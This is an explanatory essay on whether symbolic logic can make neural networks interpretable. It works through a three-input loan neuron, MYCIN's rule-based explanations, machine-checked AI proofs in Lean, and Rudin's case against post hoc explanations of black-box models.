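# Readable Formulas and Black-Box Inference: Can Symbolic Logic Make Neural Networks Interpretable?

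## What are the readable formula and the black box?

Symbolic logic is the study of reasoning through formulas, which are statements in an exact notation with fixed rules for when they are true and what follows from them. A neural network is a computer program made of many small numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between them until the program behaves as its designers want. Both can turn facts about a case into a conclusion about it. Early artificial intelligence relied mostly on logic and hand-written rules, while the systems that now recognise images and hold conversations are neural networks.

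Researchers who want to bring logic back into AI often give interpretability as a reason. A person can read a formula and check each step of a derivation, but it is very hard to do the same with the numbers inside a large network. Kisby, Blanco and Moss open *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?* (2024) with this contrast, then treat logical formulas as statements that can be true of a network. They write that symbolic systems are well suited to "giving explicit inferences in a human-interpretable language", while networks are black boxes because their reasoning is so difficult to interpret. They also grant that symbolic systems are brittle and fail to adapt to new situations, whereas networks adapt well. Their field, neuro-symbolic AI, tries to keep the advantages of both.

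A black box, in this sense, is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without being able to follow how it gets from one to the other. The phrase is a little misleading for neural networks because it suggests a sealed container, and a network's owner can print out every number in it. The complaint is that these numbers don't help people follow how the network reaches its outputs.

### Neurons, weights and training

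An artificial neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one. Each input comes through a connection with a weight, a number that sets how much the input counts. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. In the simplest kind of neuron, this function is a threshold, so the output is 1 ("on") if the sum reaches a certain value and 0 ("off") otherwise. An input with a negative weight counts against switching on.

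Most networks in use have smoother activation functions, so a neuron can be partly on. Kisby and colleagues assume neurons are either on or off, though they call this unrealistic in practice. The assumption makes networks easy to compare with logic, because an ordinary formula also has two possible values, true and false.

Designers usually arrange neurons in layers. The first layer holds the input, for instance with one neuron for each pixel of a greyscale image. Each later layer takes its inputs from the layers before it, and the last layer gives the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

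The weights come from training. The procedure gives the network an example with a known answer, compares the output with that answer, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the output would have been closer. It then repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) attribute the strength of networks to this ability to learn their weights from examples. But it also makes a network harder to explain, because no person chose the final weights or wrote down what any hidden neuron is for.

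### Atoms, connectives and entailment

Propositional logic is the simplest branch of logic. Its smallest statements are atoms, such as "has a job", and the connectives "and", "or" and "not" build larger formulas from atoms. An interpretation assigns true or false to every atom, which determines the truth of every larger formula. "A and B" is true when both parts are, "A or B" when at least one is, and "not A" when A is false. A reader can find the truth value of a formula of any length by working outwards from the innermost brackets.

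The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) defines two formulas as equivalent when they are true under exactly the same interpretations. One formula entails another when no interpretation makes the first true and the second false. For example, "has an income and has a job" entails "has a job", whoever the applicant is.

Propositional logic accounts only for the meaning of connectives such as "and". From "all men are mortal, and Socrates is a man", it can derive "Socrates is a man", which follows from the meaning of "and", but not "Socrates is mortal", which also depends on the meaning of "all". Richer logics handle such inferences, but they are more complex.

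### One loan decision, written twice

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a single neuron. It has three yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has an income, has a job, and has no past default. Each weight is 1 and the threshold is 2. The bank could instead have written down a formula:

(income and job) or (income and no default) or (job and no default)

With three yes/no inputs there are only eight possible applicants, so it is easy to check them all.

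| Income | Job | No default | Weighted sum | Neuron | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | off | false |
| yes | no | no | 1 | off | false |
| no | yes | no | 1 | off | false |
| no | no | yes | 1 | off | false |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | on | true, by "income and job" |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | on | true, by "income and no default" |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | on | true, by "job and no default" |
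| yes | yes | yes | 3 | on | true, by all three |

The neuron and the formula agree on every row, but a reader can reason from the formula without trying out applicants. For example, each of its three alternatives contains "income" or "job", so the formula entails "income or job". This means the bank will refuse a loan to anyone who has neither, even if their record is clean.

A mechanical procedure converts the neuron into the formula. It lists every set of inputs whose weights together reach the threshold, joins the members of each set with "and", and joins the sets with "or". For the loan neuron, this gives the three pairs plus "income and job and no default". The last alternative is redundant because the pairs are all true whenever it is true. Dropping it leaves the formula above.

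The encyclopedia's entry describes another method, which writes out the value of every atom in each row of the table where the output is true. The fifth row, for example, becomes "income and job and not no-default". Joining the four true rows with "or" gives a second exact formula, twice as long as the first. Both are in disjunctive normal form (DNF), a list of alternatives that each join atoms or negated atoms with "and". In plain English the same rule is "at least two of the three", which is shorter than either formula. All three versions describe the neuron perfectly, but they are not equally easy to read.

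Different weights can also give the same formula. Training would hardly ever produce three weights of exactly 1. It might produce 0.9, 1.3 and 1.1 with a threshold of 1.9, which would give the same result in every row of the table. The formula records only which side of the threshold each applicant falls on.

None of this is new. The first method is essentially a theorem from *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), the paper usually credited with founding the study of artificial neural networks. McCulloch and Pitts reasoned that because a nerve cell either fires or does not, its firing can stand for a proposition, and the wiring between cells corresponds to connectives between propositions. For a net without loops, they wrote a formula for each neuron in terms of the neurons that feed it, then substituted one formula into the next until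 only the input neurons remained.

McCulloch and Pitts also built nets from formulas. A cold object that touches the skin briefly can feel hot. They expressed this as a condition for a "heat" neuron, which fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. They used this condition to build a small net that reproduces the illusion. They noted that indefinitely many nets would satisfy the same formula, so a correct formula for what a net does doesn't determine how the net is wired.

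Given this history, logic and networks differ less than they first seem to. d'Avila Garcez and Odense call logic "inherently comprehensible by virtue of its compositionality", which means that the value of a formula depends only on the values of its parts. The output of a layered network depends on its parts in the same way, so if the loan formula is readable and a large network is not, something besides compositionality must account for the difference.

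### Thousands of neurons without names

A formula's readability may depend on its size and on whether its atoms have meaningful names. The loan example has three inputs, and the bank has labelled all of them. Suppose the bank replaces its neuron with a network of several thousand neurons that reads scanned bank statements. If the neurons are still on/off and there are no loops, the method of McCulloch and Pitts still applies and an exact formula exists, but its atoms will be statements such as "pixel 40,312 is dark". A formula that stops at a hidden layer will have atoms like "neuron 2,117 is on", which are definite but meaningless to a loan officer. The truth table also becomes impossible to write out, because every extra yes/no input doubles the number of rows, and twenty inputs already need more than a million.

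In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton says a model is transparent in one sense if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and points out that models with anonymous inputs fail this test. Deep networks add other difficulties. *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), a review of 273 studies by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, observes that what a deep network has learned is spread over very many parameters, and that a small change in one layer can interact with later layers in complex ways. A network may also rely on correlations that predict well but mean nothing to the people concerned.

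Researchers can sometimes supply the missing names afterwards. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in an open language model with 35 billion parameters. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy. In a harder one, activity simulated from the descriptions reversed 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching a neuron off.

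Size is a harder problem to solve. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons must stay active for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep a model's predictions almost unchanged. Across 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron had a good label, an explanation of a single step would contain a great many labels.

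### One decision, a whole model, a learning process

People who ask for an explanation may want different things. Molnar's textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* distinguishes three questions: why a model made a particular decision, how the trained model makes predictions in general, and how the algorithm creates the model.

The bank's neuron rejects an applicant who has an income, no job and a past default. According to Lipton, someone in that position might want to strengthen the next application or contest a flawed premise. Knowing that a job would have changed the answer is enough for either purpose, so the applicant doesn't need to see the rest of the rule.

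A regulator who wants to know whether the bank treats people consistently does need the rest, and for the regulator the two-of-three formula is the explanation. Explaining a whole model gets much harder as the model grows. Molnar doubts that anyone can picture even a linear model (a plain weighted sum) with five inputs, and notes that a single weight makes sense only alongside the others. In a model of house prices, the weight for the number of rooms can be negative because the model also includes floor area, and for the same floor area, fewer, larger rooms are worth more.

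Neither explanation covers how the neuron got its weights, which depends on the past loans it trained on and the procedure that adjusted it. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a net which changes through learning has an equivalent, fictitious net with fixed connections, so their logic could still describe its behaviour. But they added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation", and took learning to be a lasting physical change in the nervous system. The theorem of Kisby and colleagues is unusual in dealing with learning directly. It uses formulas to describe what one simple learning rule does to a network.

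### Three claims in one motivation

The case for logic on grounds of interpretability runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that formulas are readable. The loan formula is, but it has only six mentions of three familiar atoms. Stan and colleagues are sympathetic to symbolic explanation but warn that "symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability". They say that how well people understand a set of rules depends on its size, its form and how it is presented. Lipton suggests that an unwieldy list of rules could even be less transparent than a compact neural network.

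The loan neuron is a network that anyone who can do simple addition can follow, so the claim that networks are unreadable can only apply to the large trained networks people use. Whether it is true of those depends on what researchers can find inside them. There is a separate dispute about whether a bank should use such a network when a readable model might do as well, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for the readable model.

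The last claim is that a translation from network to formula can be both faithful and readable. This does not follow from the other two claims, even if both are true. A full table for a network with twenty inputs is faithful but too long to read. The single atom "has a job" is a readable summary of the loan neuron, but it matches the neuron on only six of the eight rows. An applicant with an income, a clean record and no job would conclude from it that there was no point in applying, although the neuron would approve the loan.

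## Why is logic expected to explain a conclusion?

The formula "has a job" was easy to read, but it would have misled a loan applicant about the bank's neuron. People who recommend logic usually expect more from it than short statements. Stan and colleagues, for example, prefer rules to the common technique of highlighting the pixels or inputs that mattered most, because they argue that symbolic explanations "align more closely with human reasoning" and can answer how and why questions. Four properties of logic support this expectation, and the loan formula is small enough to show them all.

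Logic is expected to explain a conclusion partly because it is compositional, so a reader who knows "and" and "or" can understand a formula they have never seen before. If a bank changes its rule to "(income and job) or guarantor", a reader who knew the old rule only has to learn what a guarantor is.

A conclusion can also come with a derivation, a list of steps from the premises to the conclusion, each justified by a stated rule. For example, an applicant might have an income, a job and a past default. The rule for "and" joins the premises "income" and "job" into "income and job". The rule for "or" then lets the bank add alternatives to this true statement, which gives the whole loan formula. None of these steps uses the past default, so the applicant can see that it made no difference.

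A computer can check such a derivation without information about loans, because it only has to compare each step with the permitted patterns. If someone inferred "income" from "income or job", the check would fail at that line. People can therefore trust a long derivation without trusting whoever wrote it. A computer can check a network's arithmetic just as easily, but the lines of that calculation are numbers, while each line of the derivation is a statement about the applicant.

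Finally, a person can edit one rule and see what changes. Suppose the bank deletes "job and no default" from its formula. Of the eight possible applicants, only the one with a job and a clean record but no income loses the loan. The same change is harder to make in the neuron, because adjusting a single weight or the threshold alone isn't enough. Someone has to calculate that raising the weight for income to 2 and the threshold to 3 will work.

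### WHY and HOW questions in MYCIN

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, had these properties on a larger scale. It used rules from medical experts to advise doctors on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The conclusion has a number for the strength of the evidence, here 0.8. MYCIN's rules were therefore looser than ordinary formulas, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion.

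*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reports that the developers built the rules from a library of 60 components and wrote an English template for each one. The program could then translate any rule into English, including rules that experts added later, without anyone writing an explanation for it. It could also find the rules that might identify *Neisseria* by searching for that name in each rule's conclusion.

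MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that drew conclusions about its identity, then tried to establish their conditions through other rules or by asking the doctor. It recorded these steps as a tree of goals. The doctor could type WHY to move one level up the tree, to the goal behind a question, or HOW to move down to the evidence for something MYCIN had already concluded.

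In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. The program replied that it had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also came from outside the hospital, a rule would give strong evidence that the organism belonged to a particular family of bacteria. The user typed WHY again, and the program replied that identifying the organism required knowing its family. The user then asked HOW it had established that the organism could live with or without oxygen, and it named the rule it had used. For the gram-negative finding, it answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question the user had answered.

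These explanations came from the same rules that produced the advice, so MYCIN needed no second model to approximate its reasoning. However, the explanation routines could read the rules but not the code that decided when to try each one. The developers had written their own knowledge of that code into the routines by hand, so a later change to the code could have made the explanations wrong.

### A rule without its reason

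MYCIN's developers hoped its rules would also teach medical students, and they built a tutoring program, GUIDON, around those rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey reports that MYCIN's explanations could do little to help a student.

The best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule mentions neither effect. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he knew what all the words in the rule meant but didn't understand why it was correct. MYCIN's WHY command didn't help, because the program interpreted it as "why do you want this information?" and replied with a rule and a goal. A student could follow every step from the child's age to the decision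 and still not know why tetracycline harms young children.

When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. The reason for the tetracycline rule is the same for every child, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through it each time.

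Deciding how much of the reason to give is also hard. Clancey inserts three steps between "tetracycline" and "don't prescribe it": the drug binds in growing bones, the teeth discolour, and this is an undesirable change to the body. Each step has its own reasons, and the chain soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied long before that, because they already understand why a patient wouldn't want black teeth. Clancey concludes that a satisfying explanation has to connect with something the listener already knows. This often means moving to a more general idea. For example, one MYCIN rule leads from a low white blood cell count to three kinds of bacteria. The rule makes sense once a student knows that a low count weakens the body's defences, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

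An explanation can be useful without being true. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but Clancey notes that it still works as a memory aid.

Logic can express facts about teeth and bones, so the developers could have added the reasons as further rules. Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by placing each one in the usual course of an infection. The explanation for the alcoholism rule, for instance, was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. But Clancey doubted that MYCIN should reason through these stages, because doctors often cannot observe how an organism entered the body and work it out from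 the diagnosis afterwards. On this view, the best rules for reaching a diagnosis differ from the best rules for understanding it.

MYCIN's rules were also harder to edit than they looked. One rule applies only if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The order of these conditions makes no difference in logic, but MYCIN checked age first so that it wouldn't ask whether a child was an alcoholic. Swapping them would have changed the program's behaviour. MYCIN also tried rules in the order people had entered them, which affected the order of its questions. Clancey writes in the 1993 notes that by 1978 the team was moving away from seeing rules as independently changeable and towards seeing the collection as something people had to design and maintain as a whole.

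### Michie's criteria for a learning program

The people who wrote MYCIN's rules could ask a doctor about them, but when a program learns its own rules from examples, there may be nobody to ask. In 1988 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, proposed three criteria for machine learning that take this into account. Under the weak criterion, a program only has to use examples to improve its performance on later ones. Under the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in explicit symbolic form. Under the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach its hypotheses to people, who must then be able to use them to do the task themselves.

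An ordinary neural network meets the weak criterion. A program that learned the tetracycline rule from patient records and printed it would meet the strong one. It might well meet the ultra-strong criterion too, because a student who memorised the rule would make the right decision about a six-year-old. The ultra-strong criterion, Michie's highest, requires more than readable symbols, but a program can meet it without its users knowing why a rule holds. Knowing why would matter in an unusual case, such as a child with a dangerous infection that no other drug can treat, because a doctor who knows that the harm is to the teeth can weigh it against the infection. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether people learn from a program's rules.

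### Proofs that AI systems write and computers check

People may want a derivation to show that a conclusion follows from its premises, why those premises hold, or how the system found the conclusion. MYCIN's printed rules showed that its conclusions followed, but not why the rules held. They also showed much about how MYCIN found its conclusions, because it found them by running those rules.

Recent AI-written proofs in mathematics offer a different combination. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, on 23 November 2026, and that OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger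 tables have many more products, over 3.6 million for ten rows and ten columns. A shortcut gives the determinant without working out all these products. The theorem is that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the exact result. A method is efficient here if the number of additions and multiplications it needs for a table with n rows stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^5. Written as a power of 2, n^5 is 2^(5 log n), with logarithms to base 2, so the exponent is a fixed multiple of log n. Anthropic's proof shows that the exponent for the permanent grows at least in proportion to (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's proof gives (log n)^(5/4), a weaker bound that is enough for the same theorem.

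Both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal derivation. According to a Chinese news report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude found the company's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. The two companies' proofs share some ideas and differ at important points. The Lean versions establish that the theorem follows from its premises. Those premises are definitions and axioms that mathematicians already accept, so there is little left to ask about why they hold.

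The proofs don't necessarily show how the models found them. MYCIN's trace recorded the program's steps as it ran, whereas Claude wrote the Lean file. A finished proof can omit every failed attempt, and it doesn't describe what the network's neurons did. Human mathematicians also leave out their dead ends, and nobody rejects a theorem for that reason. Lean's check gives the same result no matter who found the proof. A bank or a hospital is in a weaker position because a proof checker can't determine whether its premises about applicants or drugs are true. Anyone who suspects that a network has learned a bad premise will want to know what the network actually relied on.

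A formal proof may also be far too long to read. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. Each step is as easy to check as a step in the loan derivation, but a person can't grasp the proof as a whole.

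People still need to read the statement of the theorem. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) points out that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the intended one. Lean cannot detect this error because the intended meaning exists only in people's heads and in ordinary prose. Any formula with names that mislead its readers has the same problem.

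### Solving a problem and understanding the solution

Checking a whole proof by hand doesn't guarantee understanding either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 on a handwritten proof of the switching lemma, until every step seemed right. When Fortnow's adviser, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition behind the proof instead of the details, "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. Understanding came only years later, when Fortnow and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of the lemma. With some other theorems, though, working through a messy early proof did force Fortnow to understand them well enough to explain them.

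Sipser wanted a general idea that makes the separate steps unsurprising, which is close to what Clancey's students were missing. Both proofs established the switching lemma, but only one gave Fortnow that idea. So a derivation's correctness is weak evidence of how well it explains its conclusion.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, centred a public complaint about AI on this distinction. Their declaration, published with the list of signatories in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), describes problem-solving as "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding". They write that mathematicians used to spend years discussing and simplifying the solution to a famous problem, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. They object that AI companies often rush to announce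 solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or isolate the new ideas. They also fear that producing true/false statements ever faster could destroy "fertile ground" for new ones.

Other mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, replies that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding because it helps them solve problems. Gowers doesn't want to call either attitude wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. For example, the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than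 any one mathematician can absorb. Nguyen would let people build on machine-checked proofs in the same way.

Nguyen's argument is a good reason to rely on a theorem whose proof nobody fully understands. It gives much less support to the hope that logic will make AI interpretable, because in it the derivation guarantees the conclusion and the explanation comes later. Some of that explaining has already begun. OpenAI released 712 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Computational Complexity describes most of them as hard to read even for experts. Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of one proof and got it.

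A clearer proof would still not explain how the model found the original. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that has tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights. Gowers still thinks it is worth understanding how people find proofs, "even if we can use LLMs as black boxes".

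## Are neural networks black boxes, and does it matter?

A neural network can be hard to follow even with full access to its weights, but lack of access can be a problem too. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot follow systems such as spam filters and credit scores. A company or state may keep the system secret, people may lack the technical training to read it, or the system may be hard to follow because of how machine learning works and its scale.

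A bank could make even its three-input loan neuron opaque by refusing to publish the weights. If it did publish them, an applicant who had never seen a weighted sum still wouldn't understand the decision. Logic solves neither problem, because a bank can also keep a formula secret, and people have to learn to read formulas. The case for logic therefore rests on the opacity that comes from machine learning itself.

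Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* examines what remains opaque to skilled people with full access. Creel distinguishes functional transparency (knowing which algorithm a program carries out), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries it out), and run transparency (knowing what happened in one run on particular hardware and data). People can have one without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's data, and nobody would find that error by reading the code.

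Creel grants that someone with the weights of a fairly small network could trace every neuron's response to an image and predict the classification. They still wouldn't know why the network got the image right or how much each neuron contributed. They would know the algorithm that trained the network but not the one it had learned, so the network would lack functional transparency. A map of the parts helps with an ordinary program because programmers give each part a task, but nobody assigns tasks to neurons.

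This is the most defensible version of the charge that neural networks are black boxes. It is about what people know, so research could make it false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The 2026 work on describing single neurons gives this argument some support.

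### Simulating a model, taking it apart and understanding its training

According to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. The loan neuron easily meets this standard. A network with 35 billion weights fails, because a person doing one multiplication per second would need about 1,100 years to use each weight once.

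A large decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, is harder to classify. It may have thousands of branches, but any one case passes through only a few. An applicant could easily follow their own path, but a regulator could not understand the whole tree. Creel argues that one traceable path does not make the model transparent, since that path might just happen to be simple.

Lipton calls a model decomposable if every part of it has an intuitive explanation. Models with anonymous inputs fail this test. Clear labels aren't always enough to pass it, because a weight can change sign depending on which other inputs the model includes. This can happen to the weight for rooms in a model of house prices or, in Lipton's example, the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk.

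Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, training provably reaches a unique solution. Lipton says there is no comparable guarantee that deep learning will work on a new problem.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these three categories and calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept". It counts decision trees as interpretable but caps the depth of its standard trees so that a person can simulate them.

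### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

A post hoc explanation is one that somebody makes after training, using a method separate from the model that decides. For example, a bank could fit a short list of rules to the outputs of its network and show applicants the rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that banks, courts and hospitals should not rely on such explanations. The argument has roughly these steps:

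1. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original.
2. So a post hoc explanation of a real black box must be wrong about some inputs.
3. If people cannot know whether the explanation is right, they cannot know whether to trust it or the black box.
4. For high-stakes decisions, an interpretable model of similar accuracy is usually available.
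5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use models that are interpretable themselves.

Rudin illustrates the third step with an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. It is wrong the other 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that one can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

The fourth step is Rudin's empirical claim that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when data come as meaningful, structured features, such as age or number of past offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Rudin's team gained more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and processing it again. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision.

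### Three rules for predicting re-arrest

Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. It consists of three rules, which the user tries in order:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
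- If none of these applies, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS learned this list from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. CORELS can prove that no other list of the permitted kind has a lower total, and it did so for the Florida data in under a minute.

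American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared COMPAS with CORELS rule lists on ten test sets. The rule lists averaged about 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS about 66.0%. The standard deviation across test sets was nearly two percentage points, so the half-point difference means very little.

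Fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences.

The comparison is still weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem, because COMPAS isn't a neural network or even a product of machine learning. Experts designed it, and it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin says its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if published. The result is a good reason not to buy a secret score when three public rules do as well, but it can't show that three rules would match a network that reads X-rays. Experiments that compare rules with networks directly are better evidence on that question.

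Readability didn't make the predictions fair either. Both models wrongly predicted re-arrest much more often for black people than for white people. But the rule list at least lets a defendant's lawyer see which facts led to the prediction and argue about whether a court should use them.

### Does an imperfect explanation deserve no trust?

Rudin's first step holds for an explanation that tries to imitate the whole model, but not for an explanation of a single decision. For the rejected applicant with an income, no job and a past default, the bank can explain that it refuses anyone with no job and a past default, whatever their income. This is exactly true of the neuron, but it isn't a copy of the neuron, because it leaves open what happens to everyone else. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly replies to Rudin that such local explanations can complement an understanding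 of the whole model.

It is also doubtful that we should distrust explanations because they are sometimes wrong. The CORELS lists are wrong about a third of the time, and Rudin doesn't reject them for that. Rudin could answer that those errors are about the future, while an explanation's errors are about the model. That is a real difference, but the bank can detect many errors about the model by running the explanation and the model on the same applicant. If they disagree a tenth of the time, the bank can identify those cases and withhold the explanation. For example, it wouldn't give the explanation "has a job" if that implied a refusal and the neuron approved the loan.

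That check fails when the explanation gives the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin gives the example of models that predict re-arrest, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, someone could build a fairly accurate imitation that uses race, and its explanation would be that a person "is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That explanation would be false even if the imitation agreed with the model almost everywhere. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Someone with access to COMPAS could check whether race is an input and, if so, change it alone to see whether the score moves, but outsiders can't because the system is proprietary.

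Some popular methods have failed simpler tests. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph, for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", that look almost the same. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends such methods but cites a study in which they produced intuitively reassuring explanations for untrained models. A method that does this is not a reliable guide to what a trained network has learned.

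Both failures are reasons to test each explanation method, as the 2024 defence recommends. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), however, objects that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation even when the prediction stays the same. It argues that no improved method could fix this, because the problem comes from approximating a complex function with a simpler one.

But exact explanations can be unstable too. The applicant with an income, a job and a past default gets the loan because of "income and job". If the default disappears from the record, any two of "income", "job" and "no default" are enough, so a correct method might now answer "job and no default". The explanation has changed even though the decision hasn't, and both explanations are true.

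*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* is more persuasive when it argues that people can't properly contest a decision using an explanation that has no formal relationship to the reasoning behind it. This is a serious problem for rules that merely imitate a network. It doesn't apply to exact reasons like the one about the job and the default, although these can take a great deal of computation for a large network.

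One can defend Rudin's recommendation without claiming that explanations must be wrong. A model that people can read directly doesn't need the evidence a post hoc explanation does, that it gives the model's real reasons. If a black box and a readable model are equally accurate, that is a good reason to choose the readable one. For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests a ban on deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were.

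### Opaque people and tested drugs

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) doubt that opacity deserves so much concern. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that people hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. The physicians who could not justify their own rules to Clancey's group fit this view. Lipton notes that people aren't transparent in any of the three senses, since nobody can step through the calculations in a judge's brain.

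In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the argument as two premises, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people and that, if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Hill disputes the second premise. Human thought evolved slowly and works similarly from person to person, so its hidden parts go wrong in fairly predictable ways. AI systems change quickly and differ in data, design and goals. A system might give reasons as plausible as a person's while discriminating in a way nobody has seen before. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

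Hill is right that similar amounts of opacity can carry different risks. But a network may be easier to test than a person, even if it is harder to read. A bank can run a network on thousands of invented applicants, changing one fact at a time. No loan officer would review that many, and any loan officer would notice the pattern.

Medicine has long relied on testing where explanations were missing. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. A plausible explanation can also do harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If a black box diagnoses patients more accurately than a readable model, choosing the readable one means that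 fewer patients are diagnosed correctly. For this reason, some writers have called the preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against this charge.

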